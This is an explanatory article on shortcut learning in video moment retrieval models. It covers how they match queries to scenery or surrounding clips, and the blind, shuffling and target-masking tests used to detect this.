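# Shortcut Learning in Vision-Language Models: How Queries Become Tied to Backgrounds in Video, and the Augmentations Meant to Break the Tie

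## Finding a moment in a video from a sentence, and what counts as a shortcut

Video temporal grounding, or moment retrieval, is the task of finding the start and end of the part of a video that a sentence describes. It is done by vision-language models, which take in pictures or video together with text. People want these systems for searching long footage. Scores on the standard tests have risen a great deal since 2017, but it is less clear how much of the rise comes from recognising events. A model can often find the right part of the video by matching the sentence to a room, an object or the footage around the event. This kind of rule is called a shortcut, and the usual test counts the resulting answer as correct.

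We will use one example throughout, a sentence that Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) discuss in *The Devil is in the Spurious Correlations*: "The blonde woman works out in a gym with red lighting." We invented the timings to keep the arithmetic easy. Suppose the video lasts 150 seconds. The woman walks into the gym at 50 seconds, works out from 60 to 90, and stands around in the same room until 100. The sentence is the *query*, the stretch from 60 to 90 seconds is the *target moment*, and a good answer is a start and end time close to these.

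The task in this form goes back to *TALL* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2017). Earlier systems located actions from a fixed list, and no list covers a request like "a person runs to the window and then looks out". *TALL* replaced the list with free sentences. The task is now also called "temporal sentence grounding", "video moment localization" and "temporal video grounding" (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Video Temporal Grounding with Multimodal Large Language Model*). In a related task, highlight detection, a model rates how well each short piece of the video represents the query, and many models do both tasks at once.

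### A standard grounding model

*QVHighlights* (Lei, Berg and Bansal, 2021) introduced a dataset of the same name and Moment-DETR, the model from which most others in this literature descend. Moment-DETR treats a video as a sequence of two-second clips, so the gym video becomes 75 clips.

Two pretrained networks turn each clip into a vector. CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, encodes the clip's appearance, and SlowFast, a network for recognising actions, encodes its motion. Joining their outputs end to end gives 2,816 numbers per clip. CLIP's text encoder turns each word or piece of a word in the query into 512 numbers. These encoders stay frozen, meaning that training on the grounding task never changes their weights. The layers above cannot recover any information that the encoders leave out of a clip's vector.

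Small trainable layers then bring clips and words to a common size, and the model has to combine them. Lei and colleagues put both into one long sequence and let a transformer's self-attention mix everything with everything. Moon, Hyun and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Dependent Video Representation for Moment Retrieval and Highlight Detection*, found that Moment-DETR often neglected the sentence: in their example, clips in the target moment got equally low relevance scores for a matching query and for an unrelated one. Their explanation is that the clips of one video look so alike that their similarity to each other can swamp the contribution of the words. Their own model, QD-DETR, therefore begins with cross-attention from clips to words:

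$$\text{Attention}(Q_v, K_t, V_t) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_v K_t^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V_t$$

$Q_v$ holds one vector per clip, $K_t$ and $V_t$ each hold one vector per word, and $d$ is the length of these vectors. (Q stands for "query", an attention term unrelated to the text query.) The product $Q_v K_t^{\top}$ gives a number for every pair of clip and word. The softmax turns each clip's numbers into weights that add up to one, and the clip receives the word vectors mixed in those proportions. Because the weights cover only words, every clip has to take in something from the sentence. For the clip at 70 seconds, the weight might fall on "works out" or on "gym" and "red", since nothing in the formula favours either.

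The last stage is a detection transformer, or DETR, a design from object detection in images. It predicts a small set of spans directly, whereas older methods scored many candidate windows and then removed duplicates. Moment-DETR has ten learned slots, and each returns a centre and a width as fractions of the video's length, plus a confidence. The correct answer for the gym query is a centre of 0.5 and a width of 0.2. The model also gives each of the 75 clips a saliency score, which estimates how relevant that clip is to the query.

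In training, an algorithm pairs the guesses with the annotated moments one to one, and the loss penalises errors in centre and width as well as poor overlap. A separate loss acts on the saliency scores. One of its terms takes a clip inside the target moment and a clip outside it:

$$\max\bigl(0,\; 0.2 + S(t_{\text{out}}) - S(t_{\text{in}})\bigr)$$

The penalty disappears once the inside clip scores at least 0.2 higher. This saliency loss helps the model find moments as well as detect highlights. When Lei and colleagues switched it off, the share of queries with a correct answer (at the looser of the two thresholds explained below) fell from 54% to 45%. They suspect that the model learns little from the span losses alone about which clips resemble the sentence.

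*CVA* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) still uses SlowFast and CLIP features with a DETR-style decoder. The other main approach uses video-language models, which are large language models that take video frames as input and write the answer as text, such as "From 34.6 to 54.0 seconds."

### How the scores work

Intersection over union (IoU) is the time the prediction and the target moment share, divided by the total time they cover together. Suppose the target for the gym query is 60 to 90 seconds and a model predicts 66 to 96. The two share 24 seconds (66 to 90) and together cover 36 seconds (60 to 96), so the IoU is 24/36, or about 0.67.

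R1@0.5 is the percentage of queries for which the model's top prediction has an IoU of at least 0.5. R1@0.7 raises the threshold to 0.7. The answer above is correct under R1@0.5 but not under R1@0.7. Gao and colleagues, who adapted the measure from earlier work, used a more general form that accepts a hit among the top *n* predictions, but most papers now report results for only the top prediction.

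Another model might ignore the exercise and return the whole stretch in which the red gym is visible, from 50 to 100 seconds. The shared time is 30 seconds and the total is 50, so the IoU is 0.6, and R1@0.5 counts this as a success. R1@0.7 counts it as a failure, but only because the woman spends 20 seconds in the gym doing something else. If she had exercised the whole time the gym was visible, the room and the action would have had the same start and end, and no threshold could have distinguished a model that finds the room from one that finds the action. R1@0.7 is the better score to watch because it can detect this kind of error, but it measures precision, so it exposes a shortcut only when the shortcut produces imprecise boundaries.

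Mean average precision (mAP) covers queries that match several separate moments. The predictions for each query are ranked by confidence. If a query has two target moments, and the first and third predictions hit them, precision is 1/1 at the first hit and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is about 0.83. The mean over all queries is the mAP at one IoU threshold. Papers usually report mAP at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75, along with its average over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

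On the QVHighlights test split, Moment-DETR scored 52.9 on R1@0.5, 33.0 on R1@0.7 and 30.7 on average mAP. CVA scored 70.1, 55.3 and 47.5 on the same metrics.

### The four datasets

Most of the evidence comes from four video datasets. The figures in the table are from *Background-aware Moment Detection for Video Moment Retrieval* (2023), except those in the last column, which are the average moment length divided by the average video length.

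| Dataset | Videos | Queries | Average moment | Average video | Moment as share of video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QVHighlights | 10,200 | 10,300 | 24.6 s | 150 s | 16% |
| Charades-STA | 6,700 | 16,100 | 8.1 s | 30.6 s | 26% |
| ActivityNet Captions | 15,000 | 72,000 | 36.2 s | 117.6 s | 31% |
| TACoS | 127 | 18,000 | 5.4 s | 287.1 s | 2% |

QVHighlights consists of YouTube vlogs and news footage. Paid annotators wrote a query for each video and then marked every two-second clip that matched it, so a query can have several target moments (1.8 on average).

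Charades-STA contains videos of everyday indoor activities. Gao and colleagues built it semi-automatically from an older collection, Charades. They split its video descriptions into short sentences, matched keywords in those sentences to the names of activities that already had timestamps, copied the timestamps to the matching sentences, and checked the results by hand.

*Dense-Captioning Events in Videos* (Krishna, Hata and colleagues, 2017) introduced ActivityNet Captions for the task of describing every event in a video. Grounding research reverses this task by starting with a description and finding the matching time in the video. TACoS contains long cooking videos in which the target moments are very short.

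The labels are less precise than the decimals in the score tables suggest. *TimeLens* (2025) re-annotated three of the four datasets (all but TACoS) and found inaccurate time spans in 34.9% of the Charades-STA samples and near-duplicate queries in 20.6%. The ranking of models changed drastically on the corrected labels, and several open models fell well behind proprietary ones that had scored lower before. Some queries also reveal their own position, such as "ending credits", which anyone can guess without watching the film.

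### Shortcuts and spurious correlations

The standard general definition of a shortcut comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They sort the rules a network might learn by how widely each one works. Some rules fit only the training data. Others also work on a test set drawn from the same source, and a few of those still work when the data differ in some systematic way. A shortcut is a rule that works on the test set from the same source but fails on the changed data.

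Geirhos and colleagues give the toy example of a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy falls to chance when the shapes can appear in any corner, because it had learned their location. Shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) all separate the training pictures, so a test on similar pictures cannot show which of them the network uses. Geirhos and colleagues add that larger datasets do not remove such opportunities for shortcuts.

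A *spurious correlation* is the accidental regularity in the data that a shortcut exploits. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, set this out formally for images. A mask $m$ has the value 1 on the pixels of the foreground and 0 elsewhere, and it splits an image $x$ in two:

$$x_{\text{fg}} = x \odot m, \qquad x_{\text{bg}} = x \odot (1 - m)$$

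The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. By assumption, the foreground determines the label $y$, and the background determines another attribute $a$. The correlation between $a$ and $y$ is spurious when they occur together in the training data but have no causal link.

Waterbirds, a standard benchmark for this problem, consists of photographs of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. Labeling every bird on water a waterbird and every bird on land a landbird gives the right answer for 4,555 of the 4,795 images, or 95%, and the wrong answer for the 240 birds on mismatched backgrounds. On a test set with equal numbers in all four groups, this rule would score 50%.

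Grounding allows more shortcuts than this, because the answer is a time interval and intervals have regularities of their own. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Evidence*, name three ways of arriving at a correct interval: finding the event, answering blind (without any usable frames), and fitting the habits of one set of annotators, such as how long their intervals tend to be. Standard scores don't distinguish between the three. Another shortcut is to match the query to scenery or nearby footage. A model that does this can pass a check for blind answering because it uses the video, though the wrong part of it.

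### Two things called "background"

Papers on this subject use "background" in two senses, sometimes within a few lines of each other. Roder and Schweighofer use it for the scenery behind whatever a picture's label describes. Zhou and colleagues use it for the frames outside the target moment. In CVA, Moon and colleagues criticize models for tying queries to "static backgrounds", which sounds like scenery, but then define the background as the clips that do not belong to the moment.

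The formula above covers both, depending on what the mask selects. If it selects pixels within each frame, the remainder is the *scene*, here the gym's walls, machines and red light. If it selects whole clips along the timeline, the remainder is the *surrounding clips*, here everything before 60 seconds and after 90. The two overlap. The red walls are part of the scene during the workout, which is the target moment, and they also appear in the surrounding clips from 50 to 60 and from 90 to 100 seconds. A model could still rely on either one without the other, and a remedy for one may not address the other.

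Neither fits the formal setting as neatly as the water behind a pasted bird. The gym query mentions the gym and the lighting, so checking for them is part of the task. A model takes a shortcut when it checks the room instead of the exercise. Surrounding clips also have legitimate uses. Gao and colleagues fed their first model the footage before and after each candidate clip because both can be critical for placing the boundaries, and *Background-aware Moment Detection for Video Moment Retrieval* reports better accuracy from training on queries that describe other moments in the same video. Context cannot replace the event, however. Zhou and colleagues report that one strong model, BAM-DETR, gave nearly the same span for the gym query after they had masked the workout out of the video.

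## How training ties a query to scenery and objects

A grounding model's frozen encoders were trained to match pictures or videos with captions or labels. This training teaches them much more about *static cues*, which a single frame can show, such as places, objects and clothing, than about *dynamics*, the movement, order and change that only a sequence of frames can show. The grounding layers built on these encoders have the same imbalance, and the way people write queries adds to it.

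### Captions describe what the annotator saw

Annotators of grounding datasets usually watch the video and then describe it. Pujol-Perich, Clapés and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Caption-Based Queries for Video Moment Retrieval*, call the resulting sentences caption-based queries. Someone looking for football footage might type "when are goals being scored?", but an annotator who has just watched the goal may mention a yellow jersey, a loose pass and a volley. Captions in HD-EPIC, a dataset of long first-person cooking videos, average 16.5 words. One describes somebody picking up a tissue, including which hand they used and that the tissue was inside a plate on the countertop.

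Pujol-Perich and colleagues tested how much models depend on such detail by having a language model rewrite the captions of three datasets in vaguer terms. A second model checked the rewrites, and people corrected the ones it flagged. In ActivityNet Captions, "The man in white shirt is strumming the bongo drum" became "A person plays an instrument", and the average query shrank from 13.2 words to 4.8. Two DETR-style models trained on the original captions did worse on the new ones, with recall at an IoU of 0.3 falling by up to 32% on ActivityNet Captions and up to 77% on HD-EPIC.

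These drops do not measure the effect of the static words alone, because the rewriting also made the verb vaguer ("strumming" became "plays"), and a vague query often matches several moments, while the models had been trained on queries that match only one. Still, the models clearly rely on detail that only a person who had seen the footage would supply. In the drum example, most of that detail is static, since one frame is enough to check for a man, a white shirt and a bongo drum.

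### Where the training signal runs out

Static cues also appear in more frames than brief actions do. A drum kit stays in view for nearly the whole of a drumming video, while a single stroke takes a fraction of a second, so almost any sampled frame shows the drums and many miss the stroke. Encoders trained on still images, such as CLIP, also represent drums well before any training on video. Finally, the loss gives static cues an advantage.

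CLIP and many video-text models learn with a contrastive loss, which compares matching pairs of video and caption with mismatched ones. Let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between video $i$ and caption $j$. The loss for video $i$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. CLIP began training with a value of 0.07, and 0.1 makes the arithmetic easier. With only two captions, the loss depends on the gap $g$ between the similarity of the right caption and that of the wrong one:

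$$\mathcal{L} = \log\bigl(1 + \exp(-g/\tau)\bigr)$$

Suppose the two videos show a drummer and a footballer, and recognising the drums and the ball already produces a gap of 0.6. The loss is then log(1 + exp(−6)), or about 0.0025. Suppose instead that both videos show the same drummer, who throws a stick in the air and catches it in one and just plays in the other. The objects are identical, so recognising them produces no gap, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69.

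| Comparison | Gap from objects alone | Loss | Loss if motion adds 0.1 to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drummer and footballer | 0.6 | 0.0025 | 0.0009 |
| Two clips of the same drummer | 0 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

Learning something about motion lowers the loss by less than 0.002 in the top row and by 0.38 in the bottom row. The gradient with respect to the gap, which drives the learning, is about 200 times larger when both clips show the drummer. In this example, the model learns a useful amount about motion only from that comparison.

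Ma, Li and colleagues (2024) give this explanation for why contrastive video-text models represent actions poorly in *Rethinking Video-Text Understanding*. They add that many such models start from CLIP's encoders, so the models can lower the loss by matching objects from the start of video training. When the researchers edited captions for InternVideo, a large video-text model, a wrong object almost always lowered the caption's similarity to the video, while a wrong action lowered it less and sometimes raised it.

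Real batches hold far more than two pairs. With 127 wrong captions, each at a gap of 0.6, the loss in the example would be about 0.27, so training can still reduce it. But as long as the other videos show different things, representing objects in finer detail reduces the loss just as well as representing motion. Motion becomes necessary only when the batch contains a near-duplicate, and a random sample from a large collection will rarely include one.

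Some methods deliberately take negatives (mismatched examples) from the same video as the original. *Video Understanding* (2026) describes a method that does this, preferring negatives that share a subject, relation or object with the original. *OnlyAct* (2026), which learns representations of actions from pairs of frames, adds a negative from a different part of the same video. But another clip from the same video can show the same action, for example when a drummer drums for several minutes, and training then pushes apart two examples that should be kept together.

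Harder comparisons can make a network learn some features less well, even when the labels are right. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) tested this on images that vary in colour, shape and texture. With easy comparisons, the network represented colour well but shape and texture poorly. Lower temperatures and harder negatives changed which features it learned, but as one feature improved, another got worse.

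### Why networks settle for easy features

The formula with two captions has the same form as the standard loss for two-class classification, where research has found the same effect. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named it *gradient starvation*. In the paper's simplified setting, one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only a fraction of them. The network soon classifies the examples by the common feature, which shrinks the gradient, so it learns the rarer feature slowly. Drums in every sampled frame and a stroke in a few of them fit this pattern, although the paper's analysis is not about video.

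*Gradient Starvation* (2020) showed how little it takes. A small network had to separate two classes of points on a plane, and at first it used both coordinates and drew a curved boundary. A slight shift of the points then made it just possible to separate the classes with a straight line. After that, the network used the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, a different optimiser and standard regularisation methods such as dropout did not bring the curve back. The paper also proves a version of the effect:

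$$\frac{\mathrm{d}z_2^*}{\mathrm{d}s_1^2} < 0$$

Here $s_1$ is the strength of the stronger feature and $z_2^*$ is the trained network's response to the weaker one. Strengthening one feature thus reduces what the network learns about the other. The proof assumes two classes, two features that overlap slightly across the examples, and a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its weights. The experiments include settings outside these assumptions.

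In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested which features networks rely on when more than one predicts the label. They stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph, always pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to give the label. They then shuffled one half at a time across the test images. Accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the digits but barely changed when they shuffled the photographs. On synthetic data, networks relied on the simple feature even when it allowed only 95% accuracy and the complex ones allowed 100%.

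*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) later examined the top-ranked components of networks trained on the stacked images and found that the networks generally do learn features of the photographs. An output that ignores a feature is therefore weak evidence that the network never learned it.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, ask when a learner should abandon an easy feature. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels:

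$$\text{total cost} = L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

$L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule $p$, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits needed per example because the rule predicts imperfectly. Suppose a rule based on dynamics takes 2,000 more bits to describe than one based on scenery but needs 0.1 fewer bits per example. After 20,000 examples, the dynamics rule needs fewer bits in total. In tests on coloured digits, neural networks switched features as this theory predicts.

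For video datasets, the gain per example from using the action instead of the scenery matters more than the number of examples. If scenery predicts the training labels as well as the action does, that gain is zero, and no amount of similar data will make it worthwhile to switch to the action. More data can even do harm, since Marty and colleagues also describe cases where it makes a complicated but unreliable cue worth learning.

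A strong shortcut can also displace what a model has already learned. In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) printed a unique number on each training image and added the same number to its captions. After fine-tuning on these pairs, CLIP matched test images and captions perfectly when the numbers were present, but did worse than before fine-tuning when they were absent. Numbers on the images alone did no such damage, so the printing itself was not the cause. The damage grew gradually as the numbers identified more of the pairs, so ordinary objects could plausibly cause a milder version, though no natural cue is as reliable as a unique number.

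### How often a single frame is enough

In *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning*, Lei, Berg and Bansal (2022) measured how much video-text tests reward models for using changes over time. They trained one model on a single random frame per video, then tested it on several frames without information about their order. They compared it with a version that trained on four frames per video and had extra layers for temporal order. Given a text, each model had to pick the matching video from a collection. The table shows the percentage of texts for which each model's top choice was correct.

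| Test | One training frame | Four training frames, with order |
|---|---|---|
| MSRVTT | 36.8 | 39.9 |
| DiDeMo | 47.4 | 49.2 |
| ActivityNet Captions | 43.0 | 45.9 |
| Something-Something, full labels | 36.4 | 44.1 |
| Something-Something, templates | 42.0 | 77.0 |

On the three established tests, the model that uses frame order scores only two or three points higher than the single-frame model. With more pretraining data the differences shrank further, and the single-frame model scored slightly higher on DiDeMo. Lei and colleagues built the last two tests from Something-Something, a dataset of people handling objects. Its full labels name the objects, as in "Throwing keys in the air and catching it", while its templates replace "keys" with "something". With the templates, which name no object, the single-frame model falls 35 points behind. The architecture could therefore learn dynamics,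 but doing so helped little on the older tests.

These results are from 2022, and encoders have improved since, but the bias remains. *SemanticMoments* (Huberman, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) uses 250 generated sets of three videos: a reference, one with the same motion but a different look, and one with the same look but a different motion. Current encoders often fail to pick out the video whose motion matches the reference.

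Huberman and colleagues also criticise SlowFast, which supplies the motion features in the standard grounding model. Its two branches process the video at different frame rates to separate motion from appearance. But both train on the same action labels, and an object or scene is often enough to predict the label, as a cello is for "playing cello". Adding SlowFast to CLIP therefore doesn't guarantee that a clip's vector encodes much about movement.

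### What shared scenery can and cannot do

In the tests above, a model has to pick a video from a collection, and scenery is a good way to tell videos apart. In grounding, the video is already chosen, so if the red gym were in view for all 150 seconds, recognising it would not help the model find when the woman works out.

The arithmetic of similarity makes this exact. *Training-free Video Temporal Grounding using Large-scale Pre-trained Models* (2024) finds moments without any training on the task, by comparing the query with each frame. Part of its score for a candidate span is the average similarity inside the span minus the average outside:

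$$\text{score} = \bar{s}_{\text{in}} - \bar{s}_{\text{out}}$$

If the gym raises every frame's similarity by the same amount, that amount cancels in the difference between two frames. It also cancels in Moment-DETR's saliency loss, which uses the same kind of difference.

A model can therefore still use the shortcut in two ways. It can favour clips that show the objects or places named in the query, provided these are visible for only part of the video. It can also infer the target's position from the arrangement of the surrounding clips.

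Matching objects and places works well on QVHighlights because vlogs and news footage cut from one place to another. In *Zero-shot Video Moment Retrieval With Off-the-Shelf Models*, Diwan, Peng and Mooney (2022) split each video wherever the colours changed sharply between neighbouring frames. They used CLIP to score each piece by its best-matching frame, then merged neighbouring pieces with high scores. This procedure doesn't represent motion and wasn't trained on the task. It still reached 48.3 on R1@0.5 and 31.0 on R1@0.7 on a subset of the validation videos, two to five points below Moment-DETR's scores on the test split.

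Much of that success came from using the video's cuts. Without merging, R1@0.7 was 8.9 with fixed 15-second windows and 25.9 with detected shots. The cuts between shots are evidently good guesses for where a target moment starts and ends.

Frame-by-frame matching also answers a fair share of queries correctly on the other datasets. In *ResidualViT for Efficient Temporally Dense Video Encoding* (2025), CLIP similarities alone scored 42.9 on R1@0.5 and 24.1 on R1@0.7 for Charades-STA, and 29.1 and 13.8 for ActivityNet Captions. Not all of these correct answers rely on shortcuts. For example, the method correctly answers "the person is eating a sandwich", and a still picture can show someone eating. The scores indicate how many queries a system can answer without using changes between frames, but they don't show how a trained model arrives at its answers.

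Static matching fails when several clips in a video show the right objects. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Matching in Context*, point out that such clips can score highly even if they fit only part of the description. They added features that each encode several seconds of video and adjusted the query's vector to each video. Together, the two changes raised R1@0.5 on Charades-STA by 10 points over an earlier training-free method with the same encoder. On a version of the test with unfamiliar words, their method also beat models trained on Charades-STA, which suggests that some of what those models had learned was specific to the dataset.

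Training on annotated moments often doesn't solve the problem, even though the saliency loss compares clips from the same video, like the two clips of the drummer. In the gym example, 15 of the 75 clips lie inside the target moment and 60 outside, and only 10 of those 60 show the gym. A model that scores clips by the room alone can satisfy the loss whenever the outside clip is one of the other 50, which happens five times out of six if the clip is chosen at random. Only the remaining comparisons require the model to tell exercising from standing around, and the features it gets from the frozen encoders may barely differ between the two.

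The arrangement of the surrounding clips matters because the model's attention layers let every clip influence the prediction. For example, if a video shows a woman walking into a gym and later standing there before she leaves, a model can learn that the answer to a query about a workout usually lies between those two moments. This would explain why BAM-DETR and several other models still pointed to the workout after Zhou and colleagues had masked it. Matching objects cannot explain this result because the masked clips no longer showed a woman or a gym. The models must have used the footage on either side, the position of the gap, or a tendency to predict certain positions regardless of the video.

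## Tests that withhold the video, hide the target or change its surroundings

To find out which cue a model uses, researchers change the input so that predictions based on one cue should fail while those based on another should still work. A bias toward certain positions is the easiest to isolate, because a model can show it without any video.

### Answering without the video

Otani, Nakashima and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Hidden Challenges in Query-Based Video Moment Retrieval*, tried this on Charades-STA and ActivityNet Captions. They first looked at where the target moments lie. Each moment has a start $s_i$ and a length $\ell_i$, both as fractions of the video, and the researchers smoothed these points into a density:

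$$\hat{p}(s, \ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} K(s - s_i,\; \ell - \ell_i)$$

$K$ is a bell-shaped bump around each of the $N$ training moments, so the density is high wherever many moments have about the same start and length. It peaks at moments that begin at the start of the video and last about a fifth of it in Charades-STA and about a tenth in ActivityNet Captions.

The words of the query narrow the guess further. Charades-STA moments described with "open" tend to come at the start of a video and those described with "leave" near the end, as one would expect from people acting out a short script. The dataset also has a small vocabulary, with thirty verbs making up 93.2% of all the verbs in its queries, compared with 51.4% in ActivityNet Captions.

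Otani and colleagues used these regularities to build three systems that receive no video frames. The simplest draws 100 spans from the density and returns the most probable one, whatever the query. Another keeps a separate density for each of the 50 most frequent verbs and uses the one that matches the first verb in the query. The third, Blind-TAN, is a neural network adapted from 2D-TAN, which had the best results on ActivityNet Captions at the time. 2D-TAN scores candidate spans on a grid of start and end times. Each cell holds the visual features of its span. Blind-TAN instead fills the grid with learned numbers that are the same for every video, so only the query can change its answer.

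On Charades-STA, the system that reads a single verb beat several published models at R1@0.5, including the model Gao and colleagues introduced the task with. It did less well on ActivityNet Captions, where queries contain 2.2 verbs on average, but Blind-TAN came close to the best published score on that dataset. Spans picked uniformly at random score only 10.8% on Charades-STA and 13.6% on ActivityNet Captions.

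These results don't show whether models with access to the video ignore it, so Otani and colleagues tested that separately. They cut the test videos into short segments and shuffled them, but kept the original start and end times as the correct answers. A model that relies on the video should then do much worse. SCDM, the best model on Charades-STA, scored much lower on that dataset, but its score on ActivityNet Captions hardly changed. 2D-TAN scored almost the same as before on both datasets, and 67.9% of its predictions on ActivityNet Captions did not change.

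Most of 2D-TAN's lead over the single-verb system came from long moments, which are easy to get right without using the video. If a moment fills 60 seconds of a 100-second video, a model that returns the whole video gets an IoU of 0.6, which counts as correct under R1@0.5.

Shuffling detects only position guessing, not the separate shortcut of matching the query to scenery or surrounding clips. Suppose the segments with the red gym move to the end of the video. A model that guesses positions still predicts 60 to 90 seconds. A model that looks for red walls and a model that recognises exercise both predict the gym's new position, and their scores collapse because the test still treats the original timestamps as correct. A collapse is therefore good evidence that a model uses the video, but it doesn't show which part of the video the model uses.

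Another way to test for position bias is to change which moments the test contains. In *Reverse Distribution Based Video Moment Retrieval for Effective Bias Elimination*, Kong, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) generate test sets that reverse the usual distribution of moments, so guessing from the positions common in the original data lowers a model's score. They estimate the distribution with Gaussian kernels and tailor each set to the model being tested. Tailoring makes the test harder to pass by relying on position, but it makes comparisons between models less direct than on a fixed set of questions.

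### How people score

Otani and colleagues also gave the task to 77 people recruited online, collecting five new answers for each of 1,000 Charades-STA queries and 1,288 ActivityNet Captions queries. They scored these answers against the original labels twice, once using a random answer for each query and once using the answer that agreed best with the other four. The table shows R1@0.5.

| | Charades-STA | ActivityNet Captions |
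|---|---|---|
| Annotator who agreed best with the others | 52.1 | 44.4 |
| Annotator chosen at random | 42.8 | 35.4 |
| 2D-TAN | 39.7 | 44.8 |
| SCDM | 51.7 | 35.5 |

On ActivityNet Captions, 2D-TAN scores slightly above the higher of the two human scores, although shuffling the video leaves most of the model's answers unchanged. The annotators had watched the video, whereas the model had learned, from thousands of examples, where this dataset's moments usually start and end. A score near the human level is therefore weak evidence that a model understands the footage.

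The human scores are low in large part because each query had only one annotated moment. If the event happened twice, a person who marked the other occurrence got no credit. In 2026, Pujol-Perich and colleagues still listed this as a limitation of current datasets. The remaining tests in this section use QVHighlights, which partly avoids the problem because its annotators marked every matching clip.

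### Masking the target

Target masking removes the event and keeps the surrounding clips. In the gym example, the tester removes the content of the 15 clips from 60 to 90 seconds, keeps the video 150 seconds long, and gives the model the same query. The tester then scores the model's answer against the original target. A high score is bad because the masked clips no longer show a workout.

Zhou and colleagues reported the test in a January 2025 preprint about TD-DETR, a model they train partly on videos in which the clips around the target come from elsewhere. They set all features of the target clips to zero. Moon and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 on TD-DETR and on their own model, CVA, which they train with replacement clips chosen by their similarity to the query. They also ran a version that replaced the target's features with random noise with the same statistics.

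| Model | Tested by | Target replaced with | R1@0.7 | R1@0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | Zhou and colleagues | zeros | 5.68 | – |
| QD-DETR | Zhou and colleagues | zeros | 20.39 | – |
| TD-DETR | Zhou and colleagues | zeros | 11.61 | – |
| TD-DETR | Moon and colleagues | zeros | 21.23 | 14.00 |
| CVA | Moon and colleagues | zeros | 7.16 | 5.16 |
| TD-DETR | Moon and colleagues | noise | 2.45 | 1.03 |
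| CVA | Moon and colleagues | noise | 2.39 | 0.84 |

TD-DETR builds on the design of QD-DETR, which scores about 47 on R1@0.7 when the target is visible. Without the target, QD-DETR still scores 20.39, far above the untrained model. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model ties the query to the surrounding clips, and that their training nearly halves this reliance.

The second TD-DETR score makes that improvement doubtful. The two groups should have been running the same experiment, but Moon and colleagues got 21.23, compared with 11.61 in the preprint, and do not comment on the difference. One likely cause is that they tested a different version of the model. Two TD-DETR settings control how much of the original video and how much motion information go into the mix. Both were 0.5 in the preprint, but 0.7 for the best results in the supplement to Zhou and colleagues' October 2025 ICCV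 paper. A model from the later code could behave differently under masking. The two groups may also have inserted the zeros at different points, for example before or after rescaling the features.

TD-DETR is much less affected than QD-DETR if its score is 11.61, but no better if its score is 21.23. The second comparison mixes two groups' test set-ups, so settling the question would require running both models with the same masking code.

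On their project page, Zhou and colleagues compare models by the ratio of ordinary mAP to mAP under masking, and TD-DETR has the best ratio. But the ratio can improve even when a model's mAP under masking doesn't change. If ordinary mAP rises from 40 to 50 while masked mAP stays at 20, the ratio improves from 2 to 2.5.

They also report that TD-DETR picks a segment near the mask with lower confidence, while the older models still predict the masked span. Lower confidence is sensible when the event is missing, but R1 and mAP don't measure it. R1 uses the top-ranked span however low its confidence, and mAP depends only on the order of the spans within each query. A DETR-style model must also return spans every time, so it can't give the right answer here, which is that the event is absent.

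### Is the model finding the hole?

Zeroing the target removes the event but also reveals exactly where it was. A layer that multiplies its input by weights and adds a constant turns every vector of zeros into that constant. After the first such layer, the 15 masked clips of the gym video are therefore identical apart from their positions and differ sharply from the clips on either side, a pattern that doesn't occur in real footage.

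A model might select a block of zeros even though it never encountered one in training. Diwan and colleagues found that cuts between shots are good guesses for where a moment starts and ends in QVHighlights, so training probably teaches a model to detect stretches that are uniform inside and have clear edges. A block of zeros is an extreme example of such a stretch. The model could therefore find the block without having learned anything about gyms, and the test would still count this as reliance on the surroundings.

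The scores at the strictest threshold fit this suspicion. In Moon and colleagues' test, about two thirds of the masked queries that TD-DETR gets right at an IoU of 0.7 are still right at 0.9 (14.00 out of 21.23). At 0.9, a prediction for a 30-second target fails if it is shifted by a single two-second clip, because the IoU drops to 28/32, or 0.875. The edges of the masked span mark the start and end to within a clip. Footage of a woman entering a gym might suggest roughly when she exercises, but it would rarely be that precise.

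The surroundings may still play a part, because a model could use them to decide that the hole is the right place and then use its edges to set the boundaries. A person who saw a woman walk into a gym, then 30 seconds of black, then the same woman standing by the machines would probably also guess that she worked out during the black part. That inference is reasonable, but the test would count it as a failure.

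The surrounding clips are identical in both versions, which differ only in whether zeros or noise fill the gap. When noise replaces the zeros, TD-DETR's R1@0.7 falls from 21.23 to 2.45, and its average mAP from 20.93 to 3.82. On the validation split's 1,550 queries, this means TD-DETR hits the target's position for about 329 queries with zeros and 38 with noise. The surrounding clips alone therefore can't account for its score in the zero version, most of which depends on the zeros.

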